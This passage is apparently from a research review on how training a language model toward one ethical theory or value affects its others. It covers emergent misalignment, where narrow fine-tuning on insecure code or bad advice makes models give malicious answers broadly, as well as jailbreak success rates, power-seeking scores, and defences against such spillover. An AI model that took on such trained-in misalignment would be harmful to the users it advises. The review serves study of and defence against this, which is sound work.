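The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues attribute this to features overlapping inside a model, so that training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan explain the risk to ethical frameworks in much the same way.

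Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that carry the effect. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and ranked attention heads by how far each one moved the model toward a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have computed had a large effect:

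| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers came from only nine prompts, with sixteen answers per prompt. But the heads at the three shared positions were also partly interchangeable between copies, which suggests that they have similar functions in each copy.

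All three datasets consist of bad advice, and the overlap may not extend far beyond that kind of data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reports that in an OLMo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a mean cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a mean of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

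They also found that the effect is strongest close to the training data. They measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts whose hidden states overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted more similarly to them. Both results fit the hidden-state product in the formula.

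*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradient product directly, comparing 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to the gradients of the model's harmful answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model. Both models had already gone through the harmful training, so the results are not evidence that a developer could have predicted the damage before training.

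Some aspects of emergent misalignment may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, but the effect depended partly on superficial features of the data. The comparison with ethical frameworks is also loose, because emergent misalignment makes a model worse by nearly any moral standard, while utilitarian training improves it by one standard and may worsen it by another.

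### Remedies

Each term in the formula suggests a way to limit the harm. The measured results so far cover emergent misalignment, jailbreaks, political positions and unrelated skills, but not ethical frameworks.

A developer can add examples from the other frameworks. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is never negative, so a small enough step on a Kantian example lowers the loss on that example. But the dot product of two different examples' gradients is the same in either order, so in the life-saving lie, a Kantian example sets back the utilitarian answer just as a utilitarian example sets back the Kantian one. If both prompts are neutral, making one answer more likely makes the other less likely, but the model can learn both if each prompt names its framework.

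In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary helpful answers into harmful training data. Randomly chosen answers reduced misalignment only moderately and made the models less coherent. The best overall results came from choosing answers on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the original model. A developer could do something similar for ethics by training a trial copy toward utilitarianism, finding the Kantian answers on which its loss rose most, and adding them to the training data for the final run.

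Removing training examples can also reduce side effects. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of about 939,000 examples, and dropped the 20% with gradients most similar to those of unsafe answers. The success rate of one automated jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37% in a small Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in a Llama model, and from 48% to 41% in an OLMo model. Dropping examples that a language model had picked out as unsafe made almost no difference. Applied to ethics, the gradient method would drop the utilitarian examples whose gradients most oppose those of good Kantian answers.

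Penalising drift is the next option, and it matters where the developer measures the drift. A KL penalty on the utilitarian training prompts resists the very change the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues found that such a penalty was good at preventing emergent misalignment, but it also hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty on the current task slowed learning without reducing forgetting. They prove a bound based on drift on the *old* task:

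change in old-task score ≤ *B* √(*H*·KL/2)

where *B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the original model's answers. With scores from 0 to 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, the average score can change by at most 0.1. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar bound to justify training on old prompts again. Developers often lack the data behind a model's old skills, but anyone can write prompts that ask for a Kantian analysis. A penalty on those prompts alone would protect Kantian reasoning on request and leave the model free to become utilitarian by default.

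Another remedy removes the part of an update that conflicts with the other framework. Write *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>b</sub> for the gradients of a utilitarian and a Kantian example. If their product is negative, the developer replaces *g*<sub>a</sub> with

*g*<sub>a</sub> − (*g*<sub>a</sub>·*g*<sub>b</sub> / |*g*<sub>b</sub>|²) *g*<sub>b</sub>

which has no product with *g*<sub>b</sub>. For *g*<sub>a</sub> = (2, −1) and *g*<sub>b</sub> = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). The predicted harm to the Kantian example disappears, and predicted progress on the utilitarian one falls by a fifth, from 5η to 4η. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would be left to learn from.

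The closest method that Kaczér and colleagues tested is preventive steering. They added a vector for an "evil" persona to the hidden states during training, so that training would move the weights less in that direction, and removed it afterwards. This prevented emergent misalignment in SFT, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task at all. Adding a Kantian or utilitarian vector in the same way looks less promising, because Xu and Sun's vectors did little to separate the two frameworks.

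Finally, a developer can restrict the update. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate, and the results of Piskorz and colleagues suggest trying this early. Luo and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights linked to misalignment before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment in all three domains tested. Removing weights identified in one domain often reduced it in another.

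Freezing most of the model is not enough to prevent side effects. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which very small updates to only a few layers still produced emergent misalignment. A developer who trains only the first two-thirds of the layers, to avoid the late layers that Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan warn about, may still change the inputs to those late layers.

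## Experiments that trained a model toward one ethical theory

A few research groups have trained language models toward a single ethical theory, but none set out to test whether this damages the model's understanding of the others. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) reported the largest changes in scores. An and Du trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, toward utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. After utilitarian training, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, while the deontology score fell from 0.207 to 0.014 and the virtue score from 0.586 to 0.022. A model that gave exactly as many deontological answers as before could produce the same scores, so they don't establish that utilitarian training nearly erased the other two theories.

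### Training on disagreements

An and Du started from 680 moral dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every dilemma under each theory and choose an action, and they used its choices as labels. The labels therefore record one model's interpretation of what each theory requires. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill the soldier under utilitarianism but not under the other two theories. A utilitarian could reject that choice, for instance because a general practice of killing the wounded would do more harm than good.

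All three theories chose the same action in about three-quarters of the dilemmas. An and Du kept only the 171 on which the theories disagreed, using the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. The model was therefore trained only on conflicts, where moving toward one theory's verdict is most likely to mean moving away from another's.

The model first went through a short round of SFT on reasoning from all three theories in equal amounts. An and Du then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt (four here) and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. Two fixed rules set the reward:

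- An answer earned 3 points for choosing the target theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear.
- It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the target theory, up to a maximum of 2.

An and Du point out that the right words can't make up for the wrong action, because an answer with the wrong action earns at most 1 point and one with the right action earns at least 3. But GRPO compares answers only within a group. When all four answers choose the same action, the points for the action cancel out and the answers are ranked only by the word list, so some of the training taught vocabulary.

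The test scored only which actions the model chose, and its prompt didn't name a theory. It therefore measured the model's default choices, not how well the model applies a theory when asked.

### Why the other scores had to fall

For each theory *f*, An and Du calculated a raw score *s*<sub>f</sub>, the fraction of the theory's verdicts that the model chose. They then converted the raw scores with a softmax:

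score<sub>f</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>f</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>g</sub> exp(*s*<sub>g</sub>/τ)

The sum runs over all three theories, so the final scores add up to 1, and a gain for one theory lowers the combined score of the other two. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the formula magnifies differences between the theories. When τ is small, a theory with a modest lead receives nearly all of the total score.

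An and Du don't give the value of τ for this formula, but their results set an upper limit on it. The ratio of 0.964 to 0.014 is about 69. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 4.23, equals (*s*<sub>U</sub> − *s*<sub>D</sub>)/τ, where U and D stand for utilitarianism and deontology. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't be more than 1 and τ can't be more than about 0.24.

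It may well have been 0.1, the sampling temperature they used for the test answers. If so, the model chose the utilitarian action in 21 more of the 50 scenarios than the deontological action, and in 19 more than the virtue action. Leads of 21 and 19 reproduce all three published scores to three decimal places. The table shows invented counts that fit these leads.

| Theory | Verdicts chosen before | Score before | Verdicts chosen after | Score after |
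|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 25 of 50 | 0.220 | 45 of 50 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 24 of 50 | 0.180 | 24 of 50 | 0.014 |
| Virtue ethics | 30 of 50 | 0.599 | 26 of 50 | 0.022 |

The counts add up to more than 50 because there are only two actions, so two of the three theories must favour the same one. The model in the table gives 24 deontological verdicts both before and after training, yet its deontology score falls by more than 90%. If every answer was clear and every theory favoured exactly one action, the published scores at this temperature are consistent with any number of deontological verdicts from 9 to 25. The raw scores are needed to tell whether the number fell.

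Even a real fall in scores would be hard to call degradation. When a model chooses between two actions and the three theories disagree, neither choice can satisfy all of them. A model that always takes the utilitarian action, as the developer intended, must therefore contradict deontology wherever the two conflict. An and Du describe the result as "a sharp and exclusive focus on utilitarian reasoning", but the test didn't measure reasoning.

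### Deontology and virtue ethics in the same experiment

Deontological training raised the deontology score from 0.207 to 0.657. An and Du write that the utilitarian score "dropped" to 0.265 in this run, but it rose from 0.207. The experiment's design may explain the rise. In scenarios where deontology and utilitarianism recommend the same action and virtue ethics recommends another, rewarding deontology also rewards utilitarianism. This is a kind of positive spillover, but it comes from the labels and would occur even if the model's representations of the two theories had nothing in common.

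The gain for deontology is also less certain than it looks. If τ was 0.1, the deontological model chose the deontological action in only four or five more of the 50 scenarios than the utilitarian one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An and Du also picked the best point in each run by its score on the test scenarios. For deontology this was step 75 of 150, after which the score declined. The utilitarian result doesn't depend on this choice, since its score was highest at the last step.

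Virtue training produced no gain, and the virtue score fell as training went on. An and Du attribute this to the model's existing bias toward virtue ethics. However, at a temperature of 0.1, the starting score of 0.586 means the model chose the virtue action in only about five more scenarios than either alternative, and in no more than about three-quarters of all scenarios. This left plenty of room to improve, so the failure remains unexplained.

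### Games in which the theories agree

A softmax can make fine-tuning look harmful when it isn't, and a test can miss real harm if the two theories it compares recommend the same action. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their deontological reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Their utilitarian reward was the two players' total payoff.

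The researchers measured each model's regret under both the utilitarian and the deontological reward. Regret is how far a model falls short of the best result available under a given reward. The model trained on the utilitarian reward had as little regret under the deontological reward as the model trained on the deontological reward.

This result is expected from the game's payoffs. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. The totals are 6, 2 and 4, so cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the other player does. A perfect utilitarian therefore always cooperates and never breaks the deontological rule. But the rule allows defecting against a defector, which lowers the total, so good transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. The result is a counterexample to the idea that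 training on one theory always harms another, but a developer would learn little from it about Transplant, where the theories require opposite acts.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used SFT on similar games. They calculated the best moves for two types of player and trained copies of GPT-4o on the moves and the reasoning behind them. One type cares only about its own payoff, while the other, which they describe as Kantian, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

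They then asked both copies about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save. Both consistently favoured saving more lives, the utilitarian answer. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car if family members would be at risk, but the Kantian copy did not.

The Kantian model and the self-interested copy gave the same utilitarian answers about whom to save, so those answers aren't evidence of spillover from Kantian training. This version of Kantianism also still judges an act by its payoffs if everyone did the same, a test that doesn't forbid treating a person merely as a means. Lu and colleagues' other tests covered pricing and standard safety benchmarks, so they don't show how training affected the model's understanding of Kantianism or utilitarianism.

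### Giving each theory its own score

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* scores each theory on a separate set of 100 statements, which avoids the arithmetic problem in *MoralReason*. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues began with a Mistral model of about 7 billion parameters that would help with almost any request, including harmful ones. They had a larger model rewrite the answers to harmful requests according to a consequentialist, deontological or virtue-ethical constitution, then used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of copies of the Mistral model. Each copy was trained on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The "broad" runs used many kinds of harmful requests, while the other runs used only requests involving harassment or only requests involving illegal acts.

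They then asked each copy whether it would say things like "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions". The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each theory.

| Training | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 61 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13 | 82 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 32 | 84 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts | 56 | 75 | 86 |
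| Deontological, broad | 63 | 16 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment | 96 | 35 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts | 94 | 60 | 96 |
| Virtue, broad | 69 | 59 | 90 |
| Virtue, harassment | 65 | 47 | 95 |
| Virtue, illegal acts | 60 | 69 | 91 |

Broad consequentialist training cut agreement with deontology by 50 points. Explicit disagreement rose from 26% to 78%, so the trained copy was not just hedging. Broad deontological training left agreement with deontology unchanged and cut agreement with utilitarianism by 45 points. On An and Du's scale, this would have appeared as a gain for deontology, because its share would have grown as utilitarianism's shrank.

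In the deontological run on illegal acts, by contrast, agreement with deontology rose by 31 points, while agreement with utilitarianism fell by 1 and agreement with virtue ethics rose by 3. A model can therefore come to endorse one theory much more without endorsing its main rival much less. The theory and training method were the same as in the other two deontological runs, so the difference presumably comes from the examples, though some of it could be chance because each row is based on only one trained copy.

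Part of the opposition between deontology and utilitarianism is built into the materials. About half of the statements for each theory are ones its supporters should reject. One statement in the utilitarian set endorses always following moral rules, even when breaking them would do less harm, and a model has to disagree with it to count as utilitarian. One in the deontology set endorses a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. A model that answers both consistently will gain on one theory and lose on the other. The constitutions are just as opposed. Under the consequentialist one, rightness depends only on consequences, and under the deontological one, good outcomes never justify breaking a moral constraint. If the rewritten answers included these claims, the trained copies could have learned to reject the rival theory directly, without damage spreading through shared features.

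The virtue constitution contains no such denial of either theory, and virtue training mostly had smaller effects on both. This fits the explanation. But virtue training also barely changed agreement with virtue ethics, which was already at 93%, so it may have been a weaker intervention.

The copies became more alike in how they handled harmful requests, even as they diverged in what they endorsed. The original model gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests in a standard safety test. After broad training, the consequentialist copy did so for 8%, the deontological copy for 6% and the virtue copy for 4%. Helping someone make a weapon or harass a colleague is wrong under all three theories, and training on any of them taught the model to refuse such requests.

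These results are the best available evidence that training a model toward one ethical theory can reduce its endorsement of another. They measure only endorsement, so they don't show that the model became worse at applying the other theory.

### The missing test of competence

Measuring competence requires a separate test, with right and wrong answers under each theory. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) came fairly close to this in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, using an older kind of model. They fine-tuned separate copies of DeBERTa, which classifies text rather than writing it, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue items of ETHICS. The copies then did better than chance on the commonsense items.

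Training on one theory's items taught these models something useful for judging everyday morality. This fits the idea that the theories overlap, but it could also be because annotators with similar moral intuitions wrote all of the items. The experiment couldn't detect whether the training degraded an existing ability to judge moral scenarios, because DeBERTa can't classify them until it is trained to.

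*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma cut Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on 200 commonsense and deontology items from 78.0% to 66.5%. Two smaller models showed no such drop. Because the published score combines the two sets of items, the entire drop may have been in deontology, which was one of the training's targets.

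As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on one ethical theory and used separate tests to measure its competence in the others before and after. Comparing test results before and after fine-tuning is routine. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) charts the change in accuracy on each of the five ETHICS tasks after fine-tuning several families of models on data about human cognition, rather than on an ethical theory. Computing time is not much of an obstacle for small models either, since Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues estimate that reproducing all of their trained copies would take a few hours on a single graphics processor.

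## Experiments that trained a model toward one value and measured the rest

Research on human values has measured the side effects of training more extensively than research on ethical theories has. Several studies use the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. A researcher can train a model on one value, use the circle to predict which of the other nine should change, and score them all in the same way.

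A Kantian and a utilitarian can both care a great deal about benevolence and still disagree about the Transplant case, because sharing a value doesn't mean sharing an ethical theory. These experiments can therefore show whether training a model toward one value changes its other values, but not whether it makes the model worse at reasoning under a theory.

### The Value Alignment Tax

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a measure of how far an intervention on one value disturbs the whole set of values. They used GPT-4o-mini to write two everyday scenes for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, 264 scenes in all. Schwartz's theory divides its ten values into 56 narrower ones, such as politeness and obedience under conformity. For each narrower value in each scene, GPT-4o-mini wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, giving 29,568 items.

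In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast. He expresses hedonism by pouring maple syrup over the pancakes, and suppresses it by making the children's pancakes instead of getting himself a coffee. The second action also expresses benevolence, so some of the links between values may come from the items themselves.

The model being tested rates each action on a five-point scale, which Chen and Shen convert to a number from −1 to 1. They reverse the sign for actions that suppress the value, so a model that approves of everything scores about zero. A value's score in a sample is the average over its narrower values. They then compare scores before and after the intervention in four ways:

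- The gain is the change in the target value's mean score.
- The gain-normalised deviation of another value is its mean change divided by the size of the gain.
- The coupling matrix *R* contains the rank correlation between each pair of values' changes. The correlation is 1 if the samples in which one value rose most are also those in which the other did, and 0 if there is no such relation.
- The system-level tax summarises the whole matrix:

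tax = √(Σ *R*<sub>uw</sub>²) / √10

The sum is over all entries in the matrix, and 10 is the number of values. The invented example below has three values and four scenes, and the target value is security.

| Change in score | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Benevolence | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Stimulation | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

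Security's gain is 0.30. Stimulation has a deviation of −0.15/0.30 = −0.5, so it lost half a point for every point that security gained. Benevolence didn't change on average, so its deviation is 0, but it rose most where security rose most, so the correlation between the two is 1. Stimulation's correlation with each of them is 0. Leaving out each value's correlation with itself, the tax is √2/√3, or about 0.82. It comes entirely from the correlation between benevolence and security, so stimulation adds nothing to it even though it got weaker.

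Chen and Shen's tax counts joint movement, whether good or bad, because they regard any unplanned change as a loss of control. It would go up if training made a model more helpful and more honest in the same scenes, so it does not measure degradation. A developer could use the gain-normalised deviation to see whether the other values got weaker, but their results tables report only the gain, the tax and how evenly the tax is spread across values.

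### What prompting and training did

Chen and Shen first tried to shift DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B by putting two, four or eight example decisions in the prompt. For the four main target values, gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Gemini's largest gain on hedonism was 0.83, with a tax of 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini's smallest was 0.02, with a tax of 0.14.

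The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and with DPO, targeting one value at a time. The table shows the checkpoints from the runs meant to suppress the value of power. Under the printed formula, successful suppression would give a negative gain, but the paper treats positive gains as successes, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign for suppressed values.

| Training step | DPO gain | DPO tax | SFT gain | SFT tax |
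|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

DPO reached a gain of 0.125, while SFT never got above 0.029 and mostly moved the target slightly in the wrong direction. Chen and Shen nevertheless write that SFT "attains higher gain" with modest increases in tax. That fits their results for stimulation, where SFT's mean gain was 0.253 and DPO's was 0.081, at almost the same tax. Training meant to strengthen security instead lowered its score by an average of 0.118 under SFT and 0.148 under DPO. These runs don't show that either method is generally more efficient.

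The first DPO checkpoint, at step 40, is also odd because the tax was already 0.122 when the target had hardly moved. By step 120 the gain on the target had risen to 0.120, but the tax had risen only to 0.126. If changing the target caused the tax, the tax should have been much lower at step 40.

The paper's clearest example of harm comes from a prompt to suppress power. In a scene at a community health fair, the original model guides families to the services they need and offers to watch their children. After the intervention, it leaves families to manage on their own. Suppressing power seems to have made the model less helpful, a spillover that would worry a developer. Chen and Shen chose examples that showed large changes, so this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

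### Whether the tax exceeds chance

A value's correlation with itself is 1, so a complete coupling matrix has ten ones on its diagonal. With those included, the formula can't give a tax below 1, but the published taxes are all between 0.09 and 0.16. Chen and Shen leave the diagonal out of their charts and probably left it out of the calculation too. In that case, a tax of 0.11 means a typical correlation of about 0.04 (0.11/3).

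Whether 0.04 is more than chance depends on the number of samples. Correlations between two unrelated series of length *N* are typically about 1/√(*N* − 1) in size. If each of the 9,002 test items counts as a sample, unrelated values would have correlations of about 0.01 and a tax of about 0.03, so the published taxes would be small but larger than chance.

But the scores average over all of a value's narrower values, which suggests that a sample is a whole scene with its 112 actions. If so, the test set has only about 80 samples. Unrelated values would then have correlations of about 0.11 by chance, and the formula would give a tax of about 0.34, three times the typical published figure. Real data would rarely give a tax so far below the chance level, so on this reading the calculation must also differ from the printed formula in some other way.

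One possibility is that they divided by 10 instead of √10, which would match their description of the tax as "the average magnitude of value–value coupling across the system". Unrelated values would then have a tax of about 0.107 across 80 scenes. In the main prompting experiments, all 24 taxes for DeepSeek and Qwen lie between 0.09 and 0.12, which would be about what chance produces. GPT-4o-mini's taxes, between 0.12 and 0.15, would be somewhat above that.

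The paper's robustness checks don't establish whether the tax reflects more than chance correlations. Chen and Shen recomputed the tax on random subsets containing 80% of the scenes and found that it varied little, but the average size of 45 chance correlations would also be fairly stable. They also found that a second kind of rank correlation put the values in a similar order, which is likely for any two such measures computed from the same numbers.

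The best evidence against pure noise comes from repeating DPO with different settings of β. The ranking of values by their individual taxes stayed similar, correlating at 0.94 and 0.78 with the ranking at the lowest β. But every comparison subtracts the same original answers, so random errors in those answers would recur each time and could produce some of this agreement.

A useful baseline would be the tax between two runs of the same model before fine-tuning. If that tax were 0.11, the same figure after fine-tuning would not be evidence of spillover. Models can be quite inconsistent on subjective questions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji went with a tweet, five times per tweet at a setting that allows little randomness. The answers differed on more than half of the tweets.

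Chen and Shen also argue that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest individual taxes tend to be neighbours. Conformity, tradition and security often rank high whichever value is the target. If spillover followed the circle, the affected values should change with the target, and correlations should go from positive for neighbours to negative for opposites. The paper reports strong positive and negative links between distant values, but it reports no test of whether correlation falls with distance.

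### Lowering one value while holding the others still

Other work suggests that training can change one value without changing the others much. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train three models to rate statements such as "I believe that open and honest communication is key" with a single digit from 1 to 6. They wrote 594 statements covering the ten values and combined them with differently worded questions to make about 16,000 training examples. In each run, they set the ratings for one target value to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other nine.

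The table gives averages over ten runs per model, one for each value, on statements that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Drop in target rating | Change in other ratings | Change in others as share of drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.56 | 0.18 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 23% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 14% |

The effect on other values varied between runs. Lowering self-direction in Qwen by 2.96 points moved the other values by 0.28, while lowering security in Llama by 3.07 points moved them by 0.89. Some of this movement is probably unrelated to the target. In Falcon, the run meant to lower hedonism did not change it, but other ratings still changed by 0.24, not far below the model's average of 0.31.

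The figures for other values are averages of absolute changes, so they don't show whether ratings rose or fell. They can also hide a large effect on one value. In Llama, an average of 0.56 could mean that all nine values moved by about half a point, or that one moved by 2.5 points and the other eight by about 0.3. These results would have very different implications for entanglement, and only scores for each non-target value would distinguish them.

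Most of the examples in each run repeated the original ratings, so the training data also taught the models to keep the other values unchanged. The results are evidence that mixing in examples for the non-target values can limit side effects. They don't show whether training on one value alone would leave the others unchanged, because Nie and colleagues did not report a run without those examples.

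The models' behaviour changed as well as their ratings. The researchers tested them on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with its central value and the judgments that people who care a lot or a little about that value would probably make. Lowering a value moved judgments toward those of someone who cares little about it, by an average of about 18 points in Qwen, 11 in Llama and 5 in Falcon, on a scale where a complete reversal scores 200. DPO on the same statements had an average effect of about 1 point or less in Qwen and Falcon, and moved Llama's judgments slightly in the opposite direction.

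This test used only posts about each model's own target value, so it is unknown whether lowering security also changed judgments about loyalty or fairness. The evidence that side effects were contained therefore comes only from survey ratings.

Changes in a model's ratings don't reliably predict changes in its judgments. Training against conformity lowered Qwen's conformity ratings by 3.13 points, but its judgments of posts about conformity moved about 3 points in the opposite direction from the one intended. Llama and Falcon showed the same mismatch. Nie and colleagues attributed it to wording, since most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint. When they rewrote the statements to describe things a person actively does, the effect on judgments became positive in all three models. If ratings can change a lot while judgments barely change, a small change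 in non-target ratings may accompany a larger change in judgments.

The researchers also had the models play text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records harmful and power-seeking actions. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, as expected, and had the beneficial side effect of reducing ethical violations. Lowering power had no consistent effect. Llama's power-seeking score rose by 5.45 points compared with a control model trained on its original ratings, Falcon's fell by 1.69, and Qwen's did not change. The survey statements about power mostly describe legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, which may have little to do with seizing control in a game.

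Most of these results come from weakening a value, whereas a developer who trains toward an ethical framework wants to strengthen one. When Nie and colleagues set the target's ratings to 6 instead of 1, judgments moved by only about 4 points in Llama, 2 in Qwen and less than 1 in Falcon. The researchers suggest that the models already rated most values highly, so the ratings had little room to rise.

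Zhang and colleagues also report precise control over individual values. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and used the results to estimate how strongly each value depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the model's reasoning. They then chose the least demanding intervention they expected to work, such as a prompt if the value was easy to change or further training if it was not. They found this more precise than training on everything, with no loss of general capabilities.

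A test of general capabilities is a poor way for developers to check whether fine-tuning has changed a model's other values. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, Llama's other values moved the most, but its average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell the least (1.3 points, compared with 1.4 in Qwen and 2.3 in Falcon).

### Value profiles and harmful text

Training on values can also affect behaviour that value questionnaires don't measure. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-2-7B, each on one of 154 complete value profiles. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one group of related values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey. Each copy learned first to write arguments that fit its profile and then to predict how much someone with that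 profile would agree with various statements.

The researchers then had the models complete sentences that tend to draw out toxic text and sentences about disfavoured social groups. They compared the value-trained copies with copies fine-tuned on ordinary data and with a model that only had the values described in its prompt.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
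| Original | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Values described in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on values (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained on Alpaca instructions | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Choi and colleagues found that training models on values nearly doubled the models' toxicity. The training texts were not toxic, since an automated classifier gave only 5 of more than 8,000 samples a toxicity score above 50%. The researchers conclude that the models became more harmful because they expressed the values they had learned.

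The comparison with prompting makes me doubt that the values themselves raised toxicity. Describing the values in the prompt also moved the model's questionnaire answers toward the target profile, though less closely than training did (an error of 0.108 versus 0.076), yet it barely changed toxicity. Most of the increase may therefore come from learning to write opinionated arguments, whatever values they express. Training on grammar correction, one of the ordinary datasets, cut toxicity by more than two-thirds, which also shows how much the kind of text matters. Bias is different, since prompting alone more than doubled the rate of negative completions. But every kind of fine-tuning raised that rate too, and training on dialogue summaries raised it more than training on values did.

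The researchers compared the 154 copies on two sets of harmful requests to find out which values were associated with which harms. Copies that put more weight on hedonism produced more sexual content and more content involving physical harm. Those that put more weight on achievement produced less hate speech. Copies that put more weight on power produced more hate speech but less deception, violence and invasion of privacy, perhaps because the arguments for power in the training data often included the claim that violence must be prevented. Ten values and 25 categories of harm make 250 comparisons, so about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

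On some harmful requests, training on values actually made the model slightly safer. Choi and colleagues picked three categories of harm with especially strong links to a value, and tested the copies trained to prioritise that value. If those values cause harm, these copies should have done worse than the original model. They did a little better in all three categories:

| Harm and linked value | Original model | Value-trained copies | Copies told to disregard the value |
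|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content, self-direction | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.45 |
| Deception, universalism | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.69 |
| Political campaigning, universalism | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.65 |

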